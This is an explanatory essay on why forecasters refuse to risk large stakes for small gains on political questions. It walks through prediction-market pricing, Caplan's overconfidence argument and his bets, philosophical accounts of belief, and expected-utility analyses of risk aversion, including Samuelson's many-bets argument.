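# Why forecasters refuse to risk large stakes for small gains on political questions

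## How a bet that risks much to win little works

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events such as elections, resignations and wars. The basic type, a binary contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When someone thinks an event is almost certain, other traders usually agree, so the contract already costs 90 cents or more. A buyer at 95 cents risks losing 95 cents to gain 5. Forecasters who call a political outcome nearly certain often decline such bets, and there are several competing explanations.

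For a long time the sums were too small for the question to matter much. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa started in 1988, limited traders to positions of $500 (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Prediction Markets*, 2004). Kalshi, an exchange that got its US federal license in November 2020, may operate without stake limits. Reuters reported in *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) that traders wagered more than $1.48 billion on the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Kalshi's election volume passed $2.5 billion for the 2026 cycle, up from $1.3 billion for the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential race.

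### The contract, its price and its odds

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call binary contracts "winner-take-all" contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the exchanges that trade them in the United States, calls them "event contracts" and describes them in the Federal Register (2026) as derivatives "typically with a binary payoff structure". Political contracts cover which party will control Congress, who will win a race and by what margin, and when a candidate may drop out. Markets on the margin of victory now outnumber markets on the winner, according to KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*, but most of the money is still bet on who wins.

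Every contract has a Yes side and a No side. In the example in Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 30. The two buyers together put up $1 and the winner collects it, so the Yes buyer risks 70 cents to gain the No buyer's 30. Kalshi treats the price as the market's probability, so 70 cents means 70 percent. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say this interpretation holds if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average payoff and not about how widely the results vary. They considered this assumption reasonable for the small sums that people wagered at the time.

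Bettors outside these exchanges more often talk in odds. Dividing a contract's price by what is left of the dollar converts it to odds. A 95-cent contract leaves 5 cents, and 95 divided by 5 is 19, so its buyer is giving odds of 19 to 1 and needs 19 wins at that price to make up for one loss.

| Price of the contract | Odds the buyer gives | Profit on the stake after a win | Wins that pay for one loss |
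|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1 to 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 80 cents | 4 to 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 90 cents | 9 to 1 | 11.1% | 9 |
| 95 cents | 19 to 1 | 5.3% | 19 |
| 98 cents | 49 to 1 | 2.0% | 49 |

The likelier side of a contract is the favorite, whether it is labeled "Yes" or "No", and the cheaper side is the longshot. Roberts (2025) reported in *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket* that in September 2025 traders put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of that year at 6 percent. Someone who thought even that was too high would have bought No at roughly 94 cents. That buyer might have felt like a skeptic but was backing a heavy favorite, risking about $94 to win $6 on every 100 contracts.

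Kalshi's *Getting Orderbook Data* explains to programmers that a bid to buy Yes at some price is the same as an offer to sell No at $1 minus that price. Its page for ordinary users, *Buying Yes vs Selling No*, says there is "no inherent difference" between the two. So anyone who bets against dramatic political events, such as coups, resignations or third-party victories, will nearly always risk much to win little.

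Such bets are common on Kalshi. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices from the exchange's contracts on all subjects, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. About two-thirds of those prices were around 10 cents or less, or around 90 cents or more. The two sides of a trade together put up $1, so in about two-thirds of the recorded trades, someone risked around 90 cents or more to win around 10 cents or less.

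### A 95-cent contract and a 98 percent belief

Suppose that a contract on some political outcome costs 95 cents, and that a forecaster believes the outcome is 98 percent likely. The forecaster could spend $95 on 100 contracts. This is an ordinary size of bet: the average Kalshi trade in the data of Bürgi and his coauthors was $100, though the median was only $35. If the outcome happens, the contracts pay $100 and the forecaster is $5 better off. If it does not, the whole $95 is gone. Weighting each result by its probability gives the average gain:

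0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $95 = $4.90 − $1.90 = $3.00

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. If *q* is the forecaster's probability and *p* is the price in dollars, the average gain on one contract is *q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to *q* − *p*. Before costs, the break-even probability therefore equals the price. The forecaster's edge is *q* − *p*, here three percentage points, and each point adds one cent to the average gain per contract. Bürgi and colleagues use the same pair of numbers and put the average return before fees at 3.1 percent of the money staked.

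The $3 is an average over many similar bets, since any single bet either wins $5 or loses $95. In fifty such bets on elections, the forecaster expects 49 wins and one loss. The wins bring in $245 and the loss takes away $95, which leaves $150, or $3 a bet. A second loss would cut the profit to $50, and a third would turn it into a loss of $50.

The bet is just as fragile if the forecaster is slightly wrong about the probability. If the true chance is 95 percent, the average gain is zero. At 93 percent the bet loses $2 on average, and at 90 percent it loses $5. In conversation, a person might call any of these chances "almost certain". To profit, the forecaster has to tell a 2 percent risk from a 5 percent one for events with no known frequency, such as a late scandal, a death, a court ruling or a large polling error.

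Bettors are slow to discover a mistake of this size from experience. Someone who keeps buying at 95 cents when the true chance is 95 percent has no edge, yet is slightly more likely than not to win the first thirteen bets. If the true chance is 93 percent, the bettor loses money on average but is still more likely than not to win the first nine. One loss at this price wipes out the profit from nineteen wins.

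Such losses do happen in politics. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on contests in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin in which the eventual loser had stood as high as 90 percent. Anyone who bought at that level lost nine times what a win would have earned. A few upsets do not show that favorites cost too much, though, because one in ten contracts at 90 cents should fail if the price is fair. Polymarket claims, according to KSL, that its election markets are 98 percent accurate a day before the vote, but an accuracy rate pooled over many markets does not show how often the 95-cent contracts won. That requires win rates sorted by price, which are also the test for favorite–longshot bias, the pattern in which longshots cost more, and favorites less, than their win rates justify.

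### The same edge at even odds

Keeping the edge and changing the price can show how much of this comes from the lopsidedness and how much from the small three-point edge. In a second bet, the forecaster again buys 100 contracts, this time at 50 cents each, on a race they think is 53 percent likely to go their way.

| | 95-cent contract | 50-cent contract |
|---|---|---|
| Stake, all of it lost if wrong | $95 | $50 |
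| Gain if right | $5 | $50 |
| Forecaster's chance of losing | 2% | 47% |
| Chance of losing at break-even | 5% | 50% |
| Average gain | $3 | $3 |
| Standard deviation of the result | about $14 | about $50 |

A bet on a heavy favorite and a bet on a toss-up have the same average gain, and three points of overconfidence erase it in either case. In that narrow sense, the bet on the favorite is no more fragile.

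The two beliefs are very different, however. Lowering the estimated risk of losing from 50 percent to 47 is a modest adjustment that one good poll might justify, but lowering it from 5 percent to 2 means dismissing three-fifths of the danger that the market price implies. The lopsided bet also ties up nearly twice as much money for the same average gain, so its return on the stake is about 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for the even bet.

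However, the table also gives the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average. It is much smaller for the 95-cent contract, because that bet nearly always ends in the same small win. By this measure, the bet on the heavy favorite is the less risky of the two. It differs from the other bet in that its losses are rare but very large compared with everything the bettor has won before.

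### A wager with a person and an order on an exchange

In practice, it matters who takes the other side of the bet. The older form is the private wager. A forecaster tells a colleague that the governor is sure to be re-elected, and the colleague answers, "Then give me 19 to 1." The forecaster knows the opponent and can ask why they want the bet. The two must agree on the wording, who decides a doubtful case and how the loser will pay, and each must trust the other to pay. The wager normally stands until the event, since neither party has anyone to sell it to.

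On an exchange, the terms are standard and both sides put in their stakes at the start. According to Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?*, every trade on its platform is between two members, rather than between a member and the exchange. One member, the maker, posts an offer specifying which side to buy, the price and the number of contracts. The other, the taker, accepts one of the standing offers. The order book lists the prices and quantities of these offers, but not the traders' names or reasons.

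There is usually a gap between the highest price buyers bid and the lowest price sellers will accept. In the example in Kalshi's *The orderbook*, the highest bid for Yes is 71 cents and the lowest offer is 74. Suppose the 95-cent contract has a similar gap, with sellers at 95 and the best bid at 93. The forecaster can be a taker and buy immediately at 95, or be a maker and post a bid of 94. Buying at 94 would raise the edge from three points to four, but only if someone accepts the bid.

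A bid of 94 cents for Yes is also an offer to sell No at 6 cents, so the maker who posts it is offering long odds to anyone who wants them. The maker also has to watch the news and withdraw the bid if events make it a bad one. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found that buyers of contracts at 90 cents or more were makers 56.5 percent of the time and takers the rest.

Two friends can bet any amount at an agreed price, but a buyer on an exchange can get only as many contracts as are on offer at that price. In one Kalshi market on inflation that Bürgi and colleagues describe, a buyer could get just $33.60 worth of contracts at the best price before having to pay a cent more. An extra cent matters little for a contract priced near the middle of the range, but for the forecaster in the running example, paying 96 cents instead of 95 reduces the edge by a third.

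An exchange lets bettors sell their contracts before the result. Roberts gives the example of a favored candidate whose contract costs 80 cents and falls to 40 after a scandal. The owner can sell at 40 and lose half the stake, or hold on until the result. A bettor who sees trouble coming and finds a buyer in time may not lose everything, but this is little help when the bad news is the election result itself.

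### Four explanations of refusal

In theory, a forecaster who believes 98 percent should buy the contract at 95 cents, since a $95 stake earns an average profit of $3. Many refuse, and one explanation is that they are less confident than they claim, which becomes clear when an error would lose them money. Another is that they sincerely believe 98 percent but are cautious about large losses, so they may prefer a sure $95 to a gamble with a slightly higher average. They may also worry about adverse selection, the tendency of a bet to be accepted most readily by people who know something the offerer does not. Or they may find $3 too little to cover the fees, the months of waiting and the risk of a dispute over settlement, the official decision on who won and the payment that follows.

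## The case that refusing shows overstated confidence

In January 2007, the economist Bryan Caplan described a conversation he had often had, writing on the economics site Econlib (2007). Someone says they are sure that a Democrat will win the 2008 presidential election. Caplan offers a bet at 100 to 1, and the other person declines but is willing to bet at even odds. Caplan asked why this happens so often, since anyone who is as sure as they say should expect to make money easily at 100 to 1.

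### Caplan's four explanations

Caplan explains the refusal with a theory he calls "rational irrationality". People like to see themselves as brilliant forecasters, and they indulge the belief while being wrong has no consequences for them. When a bet means they could lose money, they think harder and admit to themselves, at least for the moment, that they know less than they thought. Caplan (2026), in *Bet On It*, applies the same theory to religion, noting that many faiths promise paradise to martyrs, yet hardly any believers are eager to die. The theory also suits opinions about elections, because a mistaken one rarely has consequences for the person who holds it.

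If Caplan is right, someone who refuses a bet was sincere when they stated their belief but became less sure once they had something to lose. One of his readers suggested, more bluntly, that people lie about being sure. In both explanations, the speaker claimed more confidence than they would act on.

Caplan also considers that people who refuse may be bargaining, since someone who would give 100 to 1 if pressed would still prefer to give 1 to 1 and so asks for that first. He grants that this has some merit, but points out that holding out for even odds usually means there is no bet at all. A person who is 99 percent sure would do better to offer 5 to 1. At that level of confidence, risking $50 to win $10 earns $9.40 on average, compared with nothing if there is no bet.

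Even odds might also be a focal point, an obvious option that two people settle on because haggling is not worth the trouble. That would explain small bets better than big ones, but people seem to Caplan even more reluctant to give odds when the bet is big. He also doubts that people feel only an even bet is fair, because few gamblers think it wrong for roulette to pay more on a single number than on black.

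Caplan counts the extra reluctance to make big bets as evidence for his theory, but ordinary caution about large losses would produce the same reluctance. He doesn't include that caution among the explanations he rebuts, and a reader raised loss aversion in the comments within hours.

### A tax on empty talk

Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok similarly argued that betting discourages people from overstating their confidence. Before the 2012 election, the forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet one of his critics that Barack Obama would win, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which ran Silver's blog, objected. Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). He wrote that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

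Suppose two pundits both call an outcome 99 percent certain. One believes it, and the other privately puts it at 75 percent. If each has to back the claim by risking $100 to win $10, the honest pundit expects to gain $8.90 on average and the exaggerator expects to lose $17.50, which gives the exaggerator a reason to tone the claim down.

Tabarrok also proposed a stricter test. Silver's model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama, and Tabarrok thought Silver should take either side of a modest bet at those odds, with a coin toss to decide which. The newspaper could even bet part of Silver's salary this way and tell him which side he had only after the election. A forecaster who might get either side gains nothing by overstating or understating the odds. But a bet at one's own odds has an average gain of zero, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly has a reason to refuse it. Tabarrok's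 scheme therefore works as a condition of employment for pundits, but is less useful for interpreting a person's refusal to bet when betting is voluntary.

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, feared that expecting people to bet publicly would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan replied on Econlib that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. He later took a harder line, writing on Econlib (2016), "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." A reader objected that a confident person may also be very averse to risk. Another answered that even such a person would accept a bet at *some* odds, which suggests that finding the longest odds someone will give is more informative than seeing them refuse one offer.

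### What a refusal at given odds proves

At odds of *n* to 1, the break-even probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), so at 100 to 1 it is just over 99 percent. The table gives the average result of a bet to win $10 for people with three different beliefs.

| Odds given | Break-even probability | Believes 75% | Believes 95% | Believes 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | +$5.00 | +$9.00 | +$9.60 |
| 5 to 1 | 83.3% | −$5.00 | +$7.00 | +$8.80 |
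| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | −$17.50 | +$4.50 | +$7.80 |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | −$40.00 | $0.00 | +$6.00 |
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | −$242.50 | −$40.50 | −$10.20 |

The person in Caplan's conversation accepts a bet at 1 to 1 and refuses one at 100 to 1. Those answers put their probability somewhere between 50 and about 99 percent. Someone who is 95 or even 98 percent sure is right to decline 100 to 1. Even at exactly 99 percent, risking $1,000 to win $10 loses a dime on average.

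Fees and caution raise the threshold further. Michael Sullivan, one of Caplan's readers, calculated that a bettor with $1,500 to gamble, who judges gains and losses in proportion to that sum, would need true odds of about 165 to 1 in their favor before risking $1,000 to win $10. So refusing the bet in Caplan's example shows overstated confidence only if the speaker claimed to be very close to certain and meant it literally.

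A refusal at shorter odds is better evidence for his view. At 10 to 1 a bettor needs a probability of only 91 percent, and many people could afford to lose $100. A commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, routinely offers to put up $10 against $100 from people who call something certain. The commenter finds that the odds people will accept are much closer to even than the odds their claims imply. A reader of Econlib reported the same trouble getting 10 to 1 on a $10 bet from people who had just claimed to be 100 percent certain. Nobody kept count in either case, but refusing 10 to 1 is much harder to reconcile with a claim of 99 percent than refusing 100 to 1.

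The forecaster in the running example, who says 98 percent and will not pay 95 cents, falls between these cases. Refusing odds of 19 to 1 implies that the forecaster's actual probability is below 95 percent plus any allowance for costs and risk. If overconfidence is the whole explanation, it need only be three percentage points. That makes Caplan's theory easier to believe here than in his own example, but a fairly small allowance for something else would explain the refusal just as well.

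### Replies from people who were "sure"

Many of the people Caplan describes never gave a number. Sullivan thought that most people call themselves sure of anything they consider at least 75 percent likely. He pointed out that bookmakers almost never offer odds as long as 3 to 1 on a major league baseball game, so a team with a 75 percent chance of winning is about as sure a thing as a fan ever sees. A friend of the commenter on Gelman's post vowed never to trust Nate Silver again after Donald Trump won in 2016. When told that Silver's site had given Trump about a 25 percent chance, the friend answered that 75 percent "is like a sure thing".

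Caplan takes "sure" to mean 99 percent. If speakers use the word to mean something else, those who decline a bet at 100 to 1 are not admitting that they overstated their confidence, though they may have misled anyone who understood the word as Caplan did. A forecaster who says "98 percent" cannot use this defense.

Long odds can also sound insulting. A reader who signed as Caliban Darklock took the offer as a claim to be a hundred times smarter than the other person, and thought that even odds show respect. Darklock's usual response was to agree to 100 to 1 if the challenger put up $50,000. Losing would then cost Darklock $5 million, a sum that neither of them could take seriously, so the bet would become a gentleman's wager. Another reader pointed out that even the person receiving long odds may not want them, because winning would mean taking $100 from a friend over a $1 bet.

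The most natural reply for an economist should be that nobody needs to offer odds of 100 to 1 if someone else will accept less. According to one of Caplan's readers, a person who expected a Democratic victory could find odds of 4 to 3 in 2007 on TradeSports, an online exchange. At those odds, someone who is 95 percent sure risks $13.33 to win $10 and gains $8.83 on average, but would lose $40.50 on average by accepting Caplan's terms. Even someone with no doubt should prefer the exchange, because it pays the same $10 and ties up far less money.

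A forecaster who passes up the 95-cent contract cannot use any of these replies. An exchange quotes exact odds, so there is no pull toward even odds, and the anonymous seller cannot take offense. There is also nobody to haggle with, and no better price elsewhere if 95 cents is already the cheapest offer. Caplan's rival explanations all come from the awkwardness of betting with an acquaintance, and an exchange removes most of it. Of the four explanations in his post, only overstated confidence is left. His case is therefore stronger for prediction markets than for the conversations that prompted it, although caution, fear of better-informed traders and the cost of waiting could also explain the refusal.

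### Caplan's own bets

Caplan follows his own advice. In July 2007 he risked $200 to win $1 by betting that Ron Paul would not be the next president, according to the list of his wagers in Caplan (2010). He gave odds of 200 to 1, twice those in his blog post.

He has built a long winning record since then. Gelman put it at 23 wins in 23 bets. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, counted 24 wins in a row in 2023, and Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) reports more than 20 public bets without a loss. At least one was close. Caplan bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 30 days after he won, as a reader of Bet On It recalled.

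Caplan's streak will probably end soon, as he has long expected. In 2014 he and Tabarrok bet that global temperatures would stay roughly flat through 2029. Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) calculates that they can now win only if the remaining four years are colder, on average, than the twentieth century. Caplan also bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his economics midterms by January 2029. Three months later, the language model GPT-4 got an A on one of them. Caplan described his "no small dismay" in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Models have improved enormously since, so he will very likely lose that bet too.

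Caplan's opponents were wrong 24 times in a row, usually at even odds, which is good evidence that some people with strong opinions are overconfident, though one of Gelman's commenters thinks they knew they would probably lose and paid a few dollars to make a statement. But the list includes only people who accepted his bets, so it provides little direct evidence about those who refused. Econlib (2013) quotes Caplan as saying that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth".

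Caplan is also selective about his bets. Gelman credits him with good judgment about "what pitches to swing at", and a commenter noted that Caplan has never said how many bets he declined. If the bets were independent and he had a 90 percent chance of winning each one, his chance of winning all 24 would have been 8 percent. At 97 percent per bet, it would have been about one half. So either Caplan was lucky or most of his bets were close to certain. A reader of Caplan (2016) concluded that someone who wins every bet has probably passed up many others he could have won.

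*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) offers some evidence less subject to this selection. It describes a public database that uses AI to find and score predictions, whether or not anyone bet on them. Caplan's predictions were more accurate than Tabarrok's, though Tabarrok ranked first because the formula also rewards making many predictions. Tabarrok advised taking the numbers "with a grain of salt", since some of what the AI counts as predictions seems to be remarks about current events.

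Caplan's record also gives some unintended support to the bargaining explanation. If his bets were about 97 percent safe, he could have given odds of around 30 to 1 and still broken even, yet he made most of them at 1 to 1. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes another even-odds bet, made in April 2026. Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will return $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan scoffs at the danger, but he is risking $250 to gain $250. There is nothing wrong with taking the best terms an opponent will accept, and the person who was sure of a Democratic victory and asked for even odds was trying to do the same.

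Still, some confident people do stake large sums or give long odds, as one would expect from Caplan's theory. The economist Yoram Bauman, his opponent in the climate bet, gave Caplan 3 to 1 when Caplan had asked for only 2 to 1, and gave Tabarrok 5 to 1. According to TaxProf Blog's *Rubin* (2026), a young economist bet his life savings of $342,195.63 that federal spending would rise in the first year of the second Trump administration, despite Elon Musk's promised cuts, and won. Stories like that circulate because the bettor won, so they are weak evidence of how common such conviction is or how often it is justified.

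### Whether bets can measure belief

Caplan defends betting as a very good way to discover what people really think in *The Silence of the Bets*, published on Bet On It. The philosopher Frank Ramsey examined that idea in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. The traditional way to measure the strength of a person's belief was to propose a bet and find the worst odds they would accept. Ramsey thought this method fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra dollar is worth less to a person who already has many, and because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, whatever they believe. To deal with the problem of money, he replaced dollars with a scale of how much the person values each outcome, which he worked out from their choices among gambles.

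He also warned that offering a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. He compared this to testing an electric field by putting a charge into it, which can disturb the field. In Caplan's theory, the offer lowers the person's confidence. The refusal therefore measures the belief after the offer, and Caplan has to infer the earlier belief from what the person said. Experimenters have since tried to observe the change directly by paying people for accurate answers about politics. The offer can also change a belief for a good reason, if the other person's eagerness to bet suggests that they know something.

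The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2024) explains what happens in that minute differently. In *Belief*, he holds that to believe something is, roughly, to be willing to treat it as settled when deciding what to do. A person can do that in most situations and sensibly stop in a few unusual ones, such as when the stakes are high or the odds are long.

Weatherson's example is a game with two sentences, one in red and one in blue. The player picks a color, says whether that sentence is true, and wins $50 if right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four," and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415." A player named Anisa has read the date in a history book and would normally rely on it. But in this game, choosing blue adds a small risk of error and cannot win her any more than red. Weatherson concludes that she should treat the date as merely probable while she plays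 and can rely on it again once the game is over.

A lopsided bet also makes people stop taking a belief for granted, since they would gain little by relying on it and lose a lot if it were false. Weatherson says that for normal people this switch is predictable, easy to reverse and involves no particular emotion. He contrasts them with a stubborn man who takes the date for granted in every situation until a $50,000 prize shocks him into doubting it. Caplan sees all refusers as like the stubborn man. On Weatherson's view, many of them could be ordinary thinkers who were honest both in treating a claim as settled in conversation and in no longer doing so when someone proposed a bet at 100 to 1.

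This defense has limits in politics. Weatherson is interested in the kind of belief that amounts to knowledge when all goes well. He excludes a television panelist's pick for next season's football champion because the panelist cannot reasonably claim to know who will win. A prediction made in January 2007 about an election 22 months away looks a lot like that pick. The defense fits someone who, late on election night with most of the votes counted, takes the result for granted but still will not risk $95 to win $5.

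A forecaster who says "98 percent" has already put a number on the chance of being wrong, so a bet at 19 to 1 does not force them to consider a possibility they had been ignoring. If they decline the bet, either the 98 percent was too high or they object to something about it besides the odds.

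## The case that refusing is sensible caution about large losses

Before the 2024 US presidential election, the economist Scott Sumner wrote on his blog that Donald Trump had a 75 percent chance of winning. He recalls that betting markets put the chance at 60 to 65 percent, but he did not bet. In December 2024 he explained why on Econlib and complained that many people cannot imagine any reason for declining a bet except fear of being wrong.

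For Sumner, a small win would not have been worth the trouble of opening an account. With $10,000 or $100,000 at stake, he thought a loss would hurt more than a win would help. He is comfortably off and nearing the end of his life, so even a big win would change little, and his wife would not enjoy watching him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He concluded that a bet "slightly" in his favor in dollars could still lower his expected utility.

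By his own numbers, the bet was much better than that. At 65 cents a contract, a $10,000 stake would have earned him $1,538 on average if his 75 percent estimate was right. He also gave Trump an even chance of winning the popular vote, which the markets put at 25 to 30 percent. He could have risked 30 cents to win 70 on that question, but he passed that up too. So his reluctance wasn't limited to bets that risk much to win little. The theory he appealed to does, however, give a way to calculate when caution justifies refusing such a bet.

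### The lowest acceptable probability

Expected-utility theory assumes that people judge a gamble by its average utility, meaning how much they value the outcomes, rather than by its average dollar payoff. For a cautious person, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so losing $1,000 lowers utility more than winning $1,000 raises it.

Suppose that someone with a bankroll of *W* can make a bet that loses *L* or gains *G*. If *u* is the person's utility and *p* the probability of winning, the bet is worth taking when

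*p* · *u*(*W* + *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*W* − *L*) ≥ *u*(*W*)

Solving for *p* gives the lowest acceptable probability:

*p*\* = [*u*(*W*) − *u*(*W* − *L*)] / [*u*(*W* + *G*) − *u*(*W* − *L*)]

The numerator is the utility that a loss would take away, and the denominator is the difference in utility between winning and losing. For someone who values every dollar equally, *p*\* is *L*/(*L* + *G*), the ordinary break-even probability. *p*\* is higher for a cautious person because the loss makes up a larger part of that difference.

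Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which equal percentage changes matter equally, so that falling from $10,000 to $5,000 is as bad as falling from $100,000 to $50,000. Logarithmic utility is also the assumption behind the Kelly stake, the share of a bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Whelan (2024) writes in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that several empirical studies have found logarithmic utility a good approximation to how people treat real risks. Whelan also calculates results for more cautious people, including some whose utility is −1 divided by their wealth.

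The table applies both assumptions to a buyer of 10,000 contracts at 95 cents, who risks $9,500 to win $500.

| Bankroll | Share at risk | Lowest acceptable probability, logarithmic utility | Lowest acceptable probability, more cautious buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9.5% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| $50,000 | 19% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| $20,000 | 47.5% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| $10,000 | 95% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

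A forecaster who puts the probability at 98 percent should refuse the bet only in the last row. With logarithmic utility, refusing makes sense if the bankroll is below about $10,600, where the stake is roughly nine-tenths of the bankroll. For the more cautious buyer, the limit is about $15,800, where the stake is about three-fifths. Such caution can justify refusing a bet that could nearly ruin the bettor, but does little to explain why someone with $100,000 would turn this one down.

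Caution about large losses can still justify refusing if the forecaster also slightly overstates their confidence. Someone with $20,000 who says 98 percent but believes 96 should refuse under either assumption, even though the bet would make money on average. Neither the caution nor the two-point exaggeration would be enough to justify refusing on its own.

Michael Sullivan also assumed logarithmic utility in his estimate for Caplan's 100-to-1 bet. On Econlib, he made the same calculation for a bet that risks $1,000 to win $100. That bet breaks even at a 90.9 percent chance of winning, but he found that a bettor with $20,000 needs about 91.15 percent and one with $1,500 needs 94.5 percent. He suspected that people who rarely gamble behave as if their bankroll were much smaller than it is. With logarithmic utility, gains and losses matter only in proportion to the bankroll, so a person who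 sets aside $100 for betting and considers risking $95 of it is in the last row of the table, whatever else they own.

The same formula gives little support for being more wary of lopsided bets than of even ones. Suppose a bettor with $20,000 and logarithmic utility buys 10,000 contracts at 50 cents on a race they think is 53 percent likely to go their way. The average gain is $300, the same as for the bet on the favorite. But this bet loses $5,000 nearly half the time, and the bettor would need at least a 56.3 percent chance of winning to accept it. They should therefore refuse it, even though they should accept the lopsided bet on the favorite.

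Sumner's refusal is also hard to justify with the formula. With logarithmic utility, he should have refused to stake $10,000 at 65 cents only if his total wealth was less than about $19,000. His refusal makes more sense if his utility bends sharply at his current wealth, so that gains are worth almost nothing to him while losses, and his wife's displeasure, still hurt. He did say that he could imagine a bet so favorable that she would insist on it.

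### Many bets instead of one

The obvious way to reduce the danger is to back many favorites, since one loss in fifty is easy to absorb if the other 49 bets win. Paul Samuelson thought people often misunderstood the safety that comes from making many bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly make 100 such bets.

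The colleague had reason to accept 100 tosses. They would earn him $5,000 on average, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of losing any money at about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nevertheless argued that someone who refuses one toss should refuse all 100.

His proof starts with the last toss. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much he had won or lost on the other 99, he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Taking 100 tosses instead of one makes an overall loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000, and people who maximize expected utility have to weigh both.

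The tosses must be independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The colleague must also want to refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could take him to, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. The bettor with logarithmic utility does not meet that condition, since in the table they refuse the $9,500 bet with a bankroll of $10,000 but accept it with $20,000. Samuelson admitted in a footnote that such a bettor might accept a long series.

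Whelan finds that this exception matters less than it seems. He studied people who, like both buyers in the table, mind a given risk less as they get richer. He found that they need more wealth to accept a longer series of bets, so someone too poor to accept one bet is also too poor to accept several. The more cautious buyer, for example, needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses and $1,103 to accept eleven. Whelan proved the result for small bets and checked it numerically for larger ones, though only at even chances.

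Whelan's calculations also suggest that the colleague's real mistake was refusing the single toss. Whelan measures caution on a scale where logarithmic utility scores 1 and the more cautious buyer scores 2. Someone with just over $10,000 would have to score above 48 to refuse one toss, but only above 8.5 to refuse 100. The colleague was an MIT professor who probably earned at least $10,000 a year. Whelan's best guess is that the colleague was loss-averse, meaning he felt losses more strongly than gains of the same size. The economist Matthew Rabin has a more general theorem about refusing small bets.

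A loss-averse person can refuse one toss and accept two without being inconsistent. Suppose they count each dollar lost from their present wealth as 2.5 dollars, so that losing $100 feels like losing $250. One toss is then worth half of $200 minus half of $250, or −$25. Two tosses offer a one-in-four chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200, which feels like losing $500. Two tosses are therefore worth $100 + $50 − $125 = $25. Samuelson's proof does not apply because, after winning the first toss, this person would be happy to risk some of the winnings on a second.

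Other critics reject the theory behind the proof. The psychologist Lola Lopes, whom Stefánsson quotes, called the colleague's choice "eminently sensible" and took it as evidence against expected utility theory. Stefánsson traces the dispute to an assumption he calls event-wise dominance: if you would decline an extra bet however the earlier ones turned out, you should also decline it before you know their results.

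He offers a lottery with 100 tickets as a counterexample, though the claim sounds hard to deny. Option A pays $3,500 if the winning ticket is between 2 and 34, and option B pays $2,400 if it is between 1 and 34. A cautious person who learned that the winning ticket was between 1 and 34 might choose the certain $2,400. Before learning this, they might reasonably choose A, because both options will probably pay nothing and A's prize is much bigger. Someone who finds those choices rational has a reason to reject Samuelson's proof as well.

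A bettor who can stop partway is also better off than the colleague, who asked for all 100 tosses. Whelan cites a 1996 result by Christian Gollier that people who grow less cautious as they get richer may accept a bet as part of such a series even if they would refuse it alone, because they can continue after wins and quit after losses. This result applies to a forecaster who bets on one election after another, but not to one who bets on fifty races that all end on the same night.

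In practice, a forecaster would choose among bets on different races, not copies of one bet. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser extended Samuelson's idea to that situation in 1987. They called someone's risk aversion "proper" if two independent risks that the person finds undesirable separately are always undesirable together. A forecaster with proper risk aversion who dislikes each of two independent $9,500 bets, one on a governor and one on a referendum, will also dislike taking both.

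Unlike Samuelson's theorem, this does not require the forecaster to refuse each bet at every level of wealth, but it does require utility to have a particular shape. Kimball (1993), in *Standard Risk Aversion*, showed that it is enough if people become less cautious and feel less need to save against uncertainty as they get richer. Logarithmic utility meets both conditions. The loss-averse person does not have proper risk aversion, since they find two tosses undesirable separately but attractive together.

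Kimball's conditions also imply that someone who has to bear one undesirable risk should invest less in another, even if the two are unrelated. A forecaster with an insecure job or an uncertain medical bill has less reason to buy contracts than someone with the same savings and a steady income, so knowing a forecaster's bankroll isn't enough to judge whether refusing is sensible.

### Favorites that fail together

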